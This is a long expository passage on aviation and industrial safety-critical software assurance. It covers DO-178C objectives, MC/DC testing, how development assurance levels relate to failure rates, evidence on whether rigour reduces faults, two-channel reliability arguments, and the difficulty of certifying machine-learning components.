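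IEC 61508 recommends techniques, whereas DO-178 sets objectives and lets developers choose how to meet them. In DO-178B, the 1992 edition, Rushby counts 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. Changes listed in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) bring the Level A total to 71 in DO-178C. Of the five new objectives, two concern data files that configure a program, one covers machine code that doesn't correspond directly to anything the programmers wrote, and two come from more detailed checks on plans and standards. DO-178C also dropped three Level D objectives on detailed requirements and source code.

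Traceability is part of all this work. For example, the spoiler system's requirements might allow the panels to rise only when the aircraft is on the ground with its engines at idle. Software developers turn this into high-level requirements, then into detailed ones that a programmer can code directly, and finally into code and tests. They record the links between these stages in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for.

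Some requirements do not come from any higher-level requirement. The developers might decide, for example, that a wheel must register weight for a fifth of a second before the computer accepts the signal, so that a bounce on landing does not trigger the panels. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. Developers must explain why it exists and pass it to the people assessing the safety of the whole system, because the delay could lengthen the landing. A similar condition contributed to the Warsaw overrun.

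Developers must meet some objectives "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. For example, the FAA explains that the person who coded a detailed requirement can't also write the test cases for it. A programmer who misread "either wheel" as "both wheels" would probably repeat the mistake in the test, and the program would pass.

Tests must also cover abnormal inputs, such as a sensor reading outside its possible range. DO-178C states that these tests should come from the requirements, so the requirements have to specify what the software does when an input is wrong. If they don't, testers find the gap while writing the tests, before running any.

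The FAA delegates much of the checking to "designated engineering representatives", employees of the manufacturers and their suppliers whom the FAA approves. They follow a project throughout and hold formal reviews at set stages. Rushby acknowledges that this may look like a fox guarding a henhouse, but cites the argument that representatives can know their systems better than outside reviewers could and that the arrangement makes more people available for the work.

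At the end, the developers write a summary for the certification authority. For each known problem that remains in the software, they describe its possible effects on safety and justify leaving it in place. Software can therefore meet its assurance level and enter service with known faults.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them and look for code that the tests never reached. A gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing. The unreached code may also be dead code, which is present because of a design error, or deactivated code, which developers included on purpose for another configuration of the aircraft. Deactivated code can stay if the developers show that it can't interfere with the rest of the code.

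Test coverage requirements get stricter as the level rises. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome.

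The spoiler computer's decision is "(A or B) and C". A is true when the left wheels register weight, B when the right wheels do, and C when the engines are at idle. The table lists all eight combinations, and its last column gives the result if a programmer leaves out the brackets. Most programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so the computer would then evaluate "A or (B and C)".

| Test | A | B | C | (A or B) and C | A or (B and C) |
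|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Raise | Raise |
| 2 | False | True | True | Raise | Raise |
| 3 | False | False | True | Keep down | Keep down |
| 4 | False | True | False | Keep down | Keep down |
| 5 | True | False | False | Keep down | **Raise** |
| 6 | True | True | False | Keep down | **Raise** |
| 7 | True | True | True | Raise | Raise |
| 8 | False | False | False | Keep down | Keep down |

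Tests 1 and 3 are enough for Level B, because the decision is true in one and false in the other. They differ only in condition A, so they show that A can change the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for condition B, and tests 2 and 4 for condition C. Tests 1 to 4 therefore achieve MC/DC. For a decision with n conditions, MC/DC can take as few as n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

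Full coverage doesn't guarantee the tests will find the missing brackets. The faulty program gives the right answer in tests 1 to 4, and those tests also achieve MC/DC on the faulty decision. The developers could meet the coverage objective and still deliver an aircraft whose spoilers rise on every take-off. Replacing test 4 with test 5, which is equally valid for the correct decision, would reveal the fault.

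Test 6, which represents an ordinary take-off with weight on both sets of wheels and the engines at power, would also have found it. Anyone testing the requirements should include this case. MC/DC is useful for checking tests that developers have already derived from the requirements, but it is a poor way to choose tests.

DO-178C relaxed the measure slightly. According to the FAA, developers may now use "masking" MC/DC, in which other conditions can change between two tests as long as they can't account for the difference in outcome. Tests 1 and 4 would then show the effect of C. A and B both change, but "A or B" is true in each test, so only C can explain why the panels rise in one and stay down in the other.

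Rushby points out that the MC/DC objective serves purposes besides thorough testing. Because the tests come from the requirements but must exercise every condition in the code, the requirements have to be nearly as detailed as the code. The measurement also exposes code that no requirements-based test can reach. Developers may propose a different method for meeting an objective if it satisfies the same intent, but DO-178B rarely states the intent. A tool that generated tests directly from the code could achieve MC/DC without serving either of these other purposes. DO-178C doesn't fully solve this problem, but it suggests that developers can justify an alternative with an assurance case, an explicit argument linking their evidence to the safety objectives.

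### Why Level A does not mean 10⁻⁹

DO-178C states, in the passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, that a software level implies no failure rate. Many published tables print 10⁻⁹ beside Level A because both follow from a catastrophic failure condition, and readers can easily mistake the number for the failure rate of Level A software. The number is the limit on how often the condition may occur. It is not derived from the level, nor the level from it, and Level A determines how carefully people must develop the software.

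The probability limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 100 times stricter than for a hazardous one. In DO-178B, however, Level A, which covers catastrophic conditions, had only one more objective than Level B, which covers hazardous ones. That objective was modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level A also required more independent checking, but nobody has shown that these additions make software fail 100 times less often. Rushby calls it a "conundrum" that higher levels require more evidence of correctness, while the failure conditions that determine the levels have limits on how often they may occur.

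An engineer who misread Level B as 10⁻⁷ failures per hour might also multiply the rates for two Level B programs and dangerously conclude that they fail together only 10⁻¹⁴ times per hour, or once in 11 billion years. Nothing in either program's development would support that figure, and programs written separately often fail on the same inputs.

The committee that wrote DO-178B examined methods for estimating the probability of errors left after verification, with the goal of setting numerical requirements. According to Section 12.3.4, reproduced in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* by NASA's Holloway (2015), the committee concluded that no available method gave results trustworthy enough "at the level required for this purpose". An applicant could still propose a reliability model, justify it in the software plan and ask the authority to agree.

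Section 12.3.3 of DO-178C is shorter than its 1992 predecessor. It still excludes guidance on predictions from development data, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which developers find defects, but it omits the earlier goal and the invitation to propose a model. Holloway considers it reasonable to infer that acceptance of reliability models fell between 1992 and 2011.

The current wording of DO-178C is narrower than people sometimes suggest, since it does not mention statistical testing of the finished program, where the obstacle is how long the test would have to run. DO-178C treats service history separately, as an alternative method, and developers who use it must show that the record is relevant and long enough.

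### Software errors and fault trees

The software has no failure rate, so engineers have nothing to enter for it in the spoilers' fault tree. Under the FAA's definitions, an error, such as a mistake in a requirement or program, can cause a failure but is not one. A failure condition can result from failures or errors. A software mistake that raised the panels in flight would therefore cause the catastrophic condition, even though the calculation of its probability covers only the valve and the output circuit.

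Under ARP4761A, the industry's guide to safety assessment methods, engineers calculate the probability of random hardware failures and rely on the development assurance level (DAL) to keep the contribution of software errors negligible, much as they rely on systematic capability under IEC 61508.

Errors do enter the safety assessment through what the FAA describes as a common mode analysis, in which engineers look for anything that could defeat the independence assumed in a fault tree, including mistakes in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance. The spoiler calculation multiplies the probability of a stuck valve by the probability of a false command. If one program controls both the valve and the panels, a single mistake in it could open the valve and raise the panels together, and the calculation would no longer give the real risk. Engineers respond by changing the design, for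 example by giving the valve a separate controller, rather than by assigning the mistake a probability.

In 1982 the FAA reported that the calculations manufacturers sent it most often went wrong because they mishandled events that were not independent. Sometimes the same failure appeared in two places in a fault tree, and the analyst had in effect multiplied its probability by itself.

### Lower levels for independent items

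A separate controller for the valve can also reduce the rigour each program needs. If the panels can rise in flight only when both programs go wrong, a mistake in one is no longer catastrophic by itself. ARP4754B lets the manufacturer account for this when assigning levels.

If a catastrophic condition requires errors in two independent items, the manufacturer can develop one item to Level A and the other to at least Level C, or both to Level B. In either case, an item needs a higher level if an error in it alone could cause a condition too severe for its assigned level. For example, the valve controller couldn't be Level C if it also controlled equipment whose failure would be hazardous.

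The option with two Level B items resembles the IEC 61508 rule under which two independent SC 2 elements count as SC 3, since both give one level of credit for independence. It saves little work on each program, because Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives. Combining Level A with Level C saves more on the second program, which had to meet 57 objectives under DO-178B instead of 66. Neither option changes the hardware limit of 10⁻⁹ for the whole failure condition.

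System designers make these decisions, not the software team. DO-178B explained how parallel designs could affect software levels, but according to the FAA, DO-178C removed that explanation from its section on determining levels. A note in DO-178C's guidance on dissimilar versions of a program says that the guidance does not discuss or intend any reduction in level.

The reduction is justified only if the two items are unlikely to contain the same mistake. If separate teams wrote the spoiler and valve programs from one specification, both programs could contain the same error about when the wheels register weight. The valve controller would be safer if it used different information, such as the aircraft's height from a radio altimeter. The valve would then stay closed in flight despite an error about the wheels.

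EASA said in a 2014 draft, which it never formally issued, that flight controls need some protection beyond careful development even if every item is Level A. Daniels and Tudor question the basis for this view. The draft relied on a position paper that certification authorities have since withdrawn, and they find that the three research papers cited there don't appear to support EASA's view. One of those papers concluded that engineers can't know whether different versions are worth their cost without measuring how often the versions fail together.

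## Whether more rigorous development makes software safer

Whether flight controls need the extra protection that EASA wants depends on how far careful development reduces dangerous failures. The argument for rigour levels is that more demanding development leaves fewer dangerous faults in a program, and that a program with fewer such faults fails dangerously less often. Both claims are plausible, but the standards also rely on each extra level of rigour making a large difference, because the limit on dangerous failures falls tenfold from one SIL to the next and a hundredfold from one development assurance level to the next.

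Graydon and Holloway acknowledge in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record. They add that people know little about whether the standards "work", or even what that means.

A direct test would be very expensive, because many teams would have to build the same system at different levels of rigor and someone would then have to count dangerous failures for years. Existing projects are also hard to study because, as Rushby points out, aircraft software companies don't publish their internal data, and outsiders usually learn about a fault only from an incident report. Researchers have therefore relied on fault counts and accident records.

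### Fault counts in C-130J software

One attempt to compare levels used software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. In about 1996, teams from Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems ran static analysis on the aircraft's Level A and Level B programs. *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) gives an account of this kind of work, which Andy German retold in CrossTalk (2003), an American defence software journal.

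German found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. Level A adds MC/DC testing, so he concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that static analysis can find. The differences between programming languages were much larger.

| Programs | Anomalies per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| C, worst | 500 |
| C, average | 26 to 167 |
| Ada, worst | 50 |
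| Ada, average | 25 |
| Ada, best (code generated automatically) | 4.8 |
| SPARK, average | 4 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share were the same for every language, an average Ada program would have one safety-related anomaly per 4,000 lines and a SPARK program one per 25,000.

Dewi Daniels, who led one of the Lloyd's Register teams, argues in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that the data can't support German's conclusion about levels. Most of the code had not yet gone through DO-178B verification when the teams analysed it. The teams also recorded every anomaly they found, from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

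Daniels examined the worst C program himself. Its design didn't match its requirements, and its code didn't match its design. The supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had given the work to a single contractor. The designated engineering representative rejected the program, and Lockheed eventually replaced it with another supplier's. Martyn Thomas, who had cited the analysis as evidence that MC/DC testing can leave many defects, told Daniels that the article had misled him.

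Daniels' objection invalidates the comparison between levels, because most of the programs hadn't yet reached the MC/DC testing that distinguishes Level A. Even if the code had been finished, the study would have been a weak test, because Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives. Comparing Level A with Level D would have been more informative.

Daniels accepts the differences between languages, which are better evidence that development methods matter. But only one program was written in SPARK. Its developers had also specified it mathematically and checked it with proof tools, so the language may not explain its low anomaly rate. The team may also have been better than the others.

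*Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) presents a case study of software already in wide use, the input and output modules for an industrial control system. An analysis tool produced 2,462 findings, or about 15 per thousand lines. After engineers reviewed them and merged duplicates, 8 significant issues remained in about 120,000 lines, or 0.07 per thousand. Stroud quotes a 2006 paper in which John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, called one fault per thousand lines world class and fewer than 0.1 exceptional.

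The tool searched for only eight kinds of defect, such as division by zero and conflicts over shared data. It could not have found a wrong requirement, so the total number of faults may be higher. Stroud also has no similar but less rigorously developed system for comparison. The low figure could be due to good development, years of users finding faults, or both.

### How many faults a safety level allows

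One of Stroud's examples shows how rarely a fault can cause trouble. A program starts a timer by copying a 32-bit clock that counts milliseconds, but the processor copies only 16 bits at a time. If the clock moves from 65,535 to 65,536 between the two copies, the program combines the old lower half with the new upper half and records 131,071, about 65 seconds in the future.

The clock is vulnerable for 100 nanoseconds in every 65.536 seconds, so each reading has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ of being wrong. If the program reads the clock once a second, it gets a wrong reading about once in 21 years. In a plant with 60 of these devices, this would happen about every four months. If every wrong reading were dangerous, this fault alone would produce 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is too many for SIL 2.

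Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, uses a formula that links the number of faults to the worst failure rate they are likely to cause. Suppose that a fault causes φ failures per hour, and that testers run the program for T hours and fix every fault they see. The fault survives the test with probability e^(−φT), so on average it adds φe^(−φT) to the failure rate afterwards. A fault with a high φ almost certainly shows up in the test, and one with a low φ does little harm. The worst case is a fault that causes one failure per T hours on average, which gives 1/(eT). With N faults before the test, the average failure rate afterwards is therefore limited by:

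λ ≤ N ÷ (eT)

Here e is about 2.718. The formula applies only if the inputs in the test have the same distribution as those in service.

Bishop assumes a test of 10,000 hours, a little over a year, and calculates how many dangerous faults each SIL allows. The numbers are below one, so he interprets them as the probability that a program contains a dangerous fault.

| SIL | Highest dangerous failure rate per hour | Dangerous faults allowed | Required probability of having none |
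|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 73% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00027 | 99.97% |

Bishop compares this with a real project whose development process complied with SIL 1. The program had 200,000 lines, and its developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop used the rate at which they were still finding faults to estimate that one or two dangerous ones remained when final testing began. That testing lasted 1,060 hours. By his formula, the average time between dangerous failures could be as short as 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours.

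The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The estimate may therefore have been too pessimistic, but 3,000 hours is far too short to confirm SIL 1. The project still met its own safety requirements because other safeguards limited the harm a dangerous failure could do.

The number of dangerous faults also depends on the size of the program. Bishop estimates that the same process applied to 10,000 lines would leave about 0.05 dangerous faults, which is good enough for SIL 1. IEC 61508 grades techniques by SIL, not by program size, so two teams can follow the same recommendations and end up with very different numbers of dangerous faults.

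### What accident records can show

Before the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, Rushby reported that investigators had never attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Warning systems that depend on software have also largely eliminated accidents in which pilots lose track of their position and fly a working aircraft into the ground or a mountain. These accidents used to account for about half of all aviation deaths.

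Rushby doubts this record shows that Level A software fails less often than once in 10⁹ hours. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had flown for far less than 10⁹ hours. He estimates that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10⁷ hours, or more often.

An accident usually requires more than a software failure:

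Accident rate = software failure rate × P(other systems don't contain the failure) × P(pilots don't recover)

Suppose that software fails once in 10⁷ hours, other systems miss one failure in ten, and pilots fail to recover from one in ten of those. The accident rate is then 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the software failed a hundred times more often, but other systems and pilots each missed only one in a hundred, the accident rate would be the same. We can't tell these two cases apart from the accident record alone.

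In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) see the same difficulty in the record of Airbus' flight controls. These controls use different versions of software and apparently have had no critical failure. That may be because the software hardly ever fails, or because it fails occasionally and another version keeps the aircraft safe.

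Rushby suggests other reasons for aviation's good record. Investigators study every accident and incident. New aircraft resemble old ones, so standards based on experience still fit. A few companies with long experience do most of the work, and aircraft makers supervise their suppliers closely. If these conditions explain the record better than DO-178B's objectives do, Rushby expects the record to worsen as manufacturers outsource software to companies without a safety culture.

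Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, tried to measure the failure rate of SIL 4 railway signalling. He estimated that train control units and four types of interlocking (equipment that prevents signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes) had been in service for a total of 7.1 × 10⁸ equipment-hours, with no accidents caused by an unsafe failure. To avoid claiming a rate of zero, he assumed one accident, which gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. For zero observed accidents, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

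A SIL limits dangerous failures, and most of these don't cause an accident. Nobody publishes enough data on unsafe signalling failures, so Short used trains that pass red signals as a guide. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, there were about 200 potentially dangerous cases a year and four accidents in total, or one for every 500 cases. He therefore allowed for between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, which gave 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, the SIL 2 band.

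This doesn't show that the equipment fails to meet SIL 4. Short's estimate depends on an accident that didn't happen, and he had no figures for many types of equipment. With plausible guesses for the missing figures, the rate fell to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. Short knew first-hand of only two or three unsafe failures, but acknowledged that others could go unnoticed, for example if a signal wrongly showed green when nobody was there to see it.

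Even a confirmed rate of 10⁻⁸ would not show that SIL 4 development is better than SIL 2, because Short had no SIL 2 equipment for comparison. The European railway software standard sets the same software measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, so any difference between equipment at those two levels would have to come from something other than those measures.

### Where rigour does not reach

Rushby reports that essentially all known failures of flight software came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. This supports part of the case for rigour, since DO-178B focuses on making code match its requirements and seems to do that well. But it also means that more checking of code against requirements would prevent few of the remaining failures.

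Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 that pitched down in 2008, is an example. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, the false readings included brief spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the flight control computers detected a spike, they ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present when that time ended, they could accept it as real. This happened on flight 72, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not about to stall. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

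*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) attributes the accident to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes, which had no backup of a different design. Even a perfect implementation of this algorithm would have had the problem, and it would have passed tests based on the algorithm. To find the problem, someone had to ask what would happen if two spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart.

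Littlewood and Rushby also describe an Airbus A340 that, in 2005, ran short of fuel in the tanks feeding its engines while other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one with the better self-assessed health took control. Both had faults, and the one in control couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The independent alarm didn't help because the requirements for the fuel computers and the warning computer contained the same mistake about what made a fuel computer healthy.

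A mistake made even earlier can give software the wrong level. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Its simulator tests did not include the other alerts that a faulty sensor could set off. In two accidents, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly while the pilots were dealing with several warnings, and 346 people died.

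If Boeing had recognised that unintended activation could be catastrophic, the FAA's rule against single failures with catastrophic effects would have prohibited a design that relied on one sensor. Developing the same function to Level A instead of Level C would not have helped, because the software did what its requirements specified.

These cases show that the benefit of rigour depends on decisions engineers make before anyone writes code. Rushby suggests extending safety analysis into the software requirements and adding simple monitors that check whether the whole system is behaving safely.

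### Critics and defenders of process standards

McDermid questions how much evidence there is that risk varies with the level of rigour. He prefers evidence about the finished product to evidence that developers followed a prescribed process. In the spoiler example, a proof that the program never raises the panels while the engines are at power would be product evidence, and a record of code reviews would be process evidence. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly write in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers justify their software mainly by appealing to the standards, with test results and similar evidence as support.

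Bishop, like Ladkin, finds no technical basis for linking IEC 61508's techniques to particular failure rates. He argues that such a link could at best hold on average, so it couldn't guarantee the failure rate of any particular program. He considers it an abuse of the standard to claim a failure rate simply because developers used the listed techniques. Felix Redmill, a British safety consultant, had warned in 2000 that engineers often used SILs without understanding them, which led to misuse.

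In 2007 the US National Academies published *Software for Dependable Systems*, which recommended that developers state explicitly what they claim about their software, provide evidence for each claim and have the necessary expertise. Martyn Thomas, one of its editors, later asked in *Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) whether safety standards met the report's recommendations and whether they had a sound basis in computer science.

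Defenders of DO-178C can answer part of this criticism. The document may contain a good argument for how its objectives make software safe, even though it doesn't state that argument directly. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, reconstructed the argument as an explicit assurance case, and Holloway and Graydon (2018) continued the work for the FAA under the same title.

For the spoiler program, an argument of this kind might start with the claim that the program does what the aircraft needs. This claim depends on narrower ones, for example that the software requirements match the system's requirements and that the code meets them. Reviews and tests support each narrower claim. Once the argument is explicit, critics can look for a missing step, and developers who want to replace an objective can see what its replacement must achieve. But the reconstruction can't show how much each objective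 reduces the failure rate, which would need data from real projects.

Rushby also defends standards as a solid minimum, since they draw on the experience of many people. Developers who write their own safety argument can fit it more closely to their system, but they can also write a bad one. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. The critics are right that the standards lack evidence for their levels, but this doesn't show that individual safety arguments would work better.

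### The probability that software is fault-free

Rushby credits Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood with a possible solution to his "conundrum" about how evidence of correctness can support a limit on failure rates. Rigorous development may give reason to believe that a program has no dangerous faults and will therefore never fail dangerously, even though it doesn't directly show that the program fails once in 10⁹ hours. The three researchers call such a program "perfect". It must meet the requirements it should have had, not just the written ones.

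A fault-free program can't fail, so:

P(failure) = P(program has a fault) × P(failure if it has a fault)

According to Rushby, the nuclear industry assumes that the program has a fault and tests it until its probability of failure on demand is below about 10⁻³. Aviation in effect assumes that a faulty program will fail and relies on development to make a fault very unlikely. If nuclear regulators accepted that a carefully built program had only a 10% chance of having a fault, testing would have to confirm a failure probability of only 10⁻², given a fault, for the same overall result. By the 3/n rule, that would take 300 failure-free demands instead of 3,000.

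Rushby applies the same formula to Level A software. He takes an overall failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ and supposes that extensive testing of the whole aircraft has already reduced the second probability to 10⁻³. Level A development then needs to account for only the remaining 10⁻⁴, or one faulty program in 10,000. This rough calculation suggests that rigour could be contributing much less to the safety record than the limit of 10⁻⁹ implies.

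Littlewood and Rushby extend the idea to systems with two channels. Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The second is much simpler and uses no software for its main task.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that if B has a fault, it fails every time A does. Then:

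P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

For example, suppose that testing supports a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for A, and that assessors see a 1% chance that B has a fault:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs in this way, because both programs may fail on the same difficult inputs. Here the second probability is the probability that B has a fault at all, which doesn't depend on the demand. If both probabilities are known exactly, a failure of A on one demand gives no further information about whether B has a fault.

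Either channel must be able to bring the system to a safe state alone, and the two channels must share almost no equipment. The tests of channel A must use realistic inputs and detect every failure. If anyone finds a fault in channel B during its final assessment, the claim that it is fault-free no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby say that developers must replace the whole channel.

In practice, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in a way that suggests its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor should also worry about B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding C, the probability of a problem that defeats both channels:

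P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the lowest figure that the UK nuclear industry accepts for common-cause faults. This raises the result in the example from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. C accounts for more than 90% of that, so testing A ten times more thoroughly would barely change it. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* reaches the same figure with 10⁻³ for each channel. The A340's fuel system failed because of this kind of shared mistake.

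A later method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo avoids the assumption that the assessor's beliefs are independent. It multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. If the assessor is 95% confident in the 10⁻⁴ for A and 90% confident in the 10⁻² for B, the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident in 10⁻⁶ for the system. The assessor must still account for any shared problem when choosing these figures.

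A second channel can also cause trouble by acting when it shouldn't. An unnecessary reactor shutdown costs money, but a monitor that wrongly turns off a working aircraft system could be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate the risk of false alarms separately.

Zhao and colleagues raise a difficulty with using tests to support the claim about B. A long run without failures could mean that B has no faults, or that it has one with an extremely rare trigger. They found that, in the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests wouldn't increase an assessor's confidence that B is fault-free. Their analysis is stricter than the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, which assumed that a faulty program would fail often enough to miss its target.

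They propose a weaker claim, "quasi-perfection", which requires only that B's failure probability is below some very small number ε. For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that B never fails in its working life. The bound for the whole system then becomes:

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − P(B is not quasi-perfect)) + P(A fails) × P(B is not quasi-perfect)

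With the same 10⁻⁴ for A and 10⁻² for B, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a total of 10⁻⁴, which is no better than A alone. To keep the total near 10⁻⁶, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁶ or lower. So even if a channel will probably never fail in service, the uncertainty about it can be too large for the calculation.

The 1% doubt about B is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. They interpret the figure as the share of faulty programs among all those that the same development process might produce. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 300 comparable programs, all known to be free of dangerous faults, to confirm 1% from experience.

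## Where machine-learning components do not fit the existing requirements

An assessor might reasonably believe that a small conventional program has no dangerous faults. It is much harder to believe this of a neural network that recognises objects in images, because its developers usually know from their own tests that it gets some images wrong.

The behaviour of a machine-learning component comes from a model fitted to data. In a neural network, the model is a long series of simple calculations that use many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers closely match the labels people have given a set of examples. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, but nobody chooses the individual weights.

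In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tested how far a machine-learning component can satisfy DO-178C. Their system finds and reads airport signs in images from a camera on the aircraft. They consider Level D sufficient if the system only displays the signs to pilots, who remain responsible for looking outside. It needs Level C if it can warn the crew or brake when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, and Level B or A if it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself.

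After building the Level D version, they attempted Level C. They examined 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the final program, and relied on the design of the surrounding system for the other five.

### Requirements and training data

A requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres doesn't tell a programmer which images contain a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show how hard it is to define a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair. An object at least 8 feet tall is very probably not a pedestrian, but many shorter objects aren't pedestrians either. The programmer would also need definitions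 of "leg" and "head", which are no easier to write.

Partial rules are still useful because they can apply to every possible image, whereas a training set covers only the images in it. For example, a pedestrian who moves one pixel to the right in the image is still a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write the strongest partial rules they can, and to use machine learning only where a conventional program can't do the job. If a car only has to avoid pedestrians, a conventional program can use radar or lidar to detect any obstacle within 10 metres. A car that must hit one of two obstacles needs more than this, because it has to know which one is a person.

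Dmitriev and colleagues treat the images as the software's high-level requirements and the trained network as its detailed design. A wrong label is then a wrong requirement, and a network that learns the wrong label still meets its requirements, as the A320 software did at Warsaw. As a check, they also wrote requirements in words for the data. The images had to cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. These conditions act as an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a machine-learning component is meant to work.

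The conditions combine in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 ways. The dataset checked against these requirements had 552 images, 48 of them with snow. At least 744 combinations therefore had no image, even if the dataset covered every condition separately.

The difficulty of meeting the existing requirements comes more from the task than from the neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power, so engineers can check the network's answer for any input against the algorithm's. No algorithm can provide the right answers for a pedestrian detector in this way.

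### Tracing and human review

The developers of a conventional spoiler program can link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Dmitriev and colleagues could not do this for their networks, because training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the overall error, so nobody can identify the weights that handle signs in fog.

For the same reason, they found it practically infeasible to identify derived requirements. The spoiler program's developers can report the delay they added to the wheel signal because they chose it. If a sign detector learns to depend on the colour of the grass behind the signs, no developer chose that, so nobody knows to report it.

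Human review has a similar problem. Salay and Czarnecki point out that inspections and walk-throughs need a design that people can understand, which a machine-learned pedestrian detector lacks. If it had one, reviewers could spot bad logic even without a full specification, since everyone knows how to recognise a pedestrian.

Researchers have built tools that estimate which parts of an input most influenced a network's answer. Such a tool might show that a pedestrian detector relies on the image's average brightness, which could happen to correlate with the presence of pedestrians in the training data. Other tools learn to produce the reasons a person might give for the same answer. Salay and Czarnecki reject these reasons as safety evidence because they don't describe what the network did.

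Dmitriev and colleagues count peer review of their networks as meeting the objective that the design conforms to standards. Reviewers can check the number and type of layers in a network, but they learn much less from this than they would from reading the spoiler program, because what a network does depends mostly on its weights.

### Structural coverage

A neural network runs nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so almost any test reaches nearly all of its code. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons (the network's basic units) to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A developer could therefore meet the coverage objective with one picture of a sign in good weather.

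The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that even where existing standards can be applied to machine learning, they may not serve the intent of certification. By 2018, researchers had proposed substitutes for existing coverage measures, including a measure of how many neurons the tests activate and a version of MC/DC for neural networks. Salay and Czarnecki thought that measures like these could serve the same purpose as the originals. Five years later, Dmitriev and colleagues still found no relevant measure for their networks.

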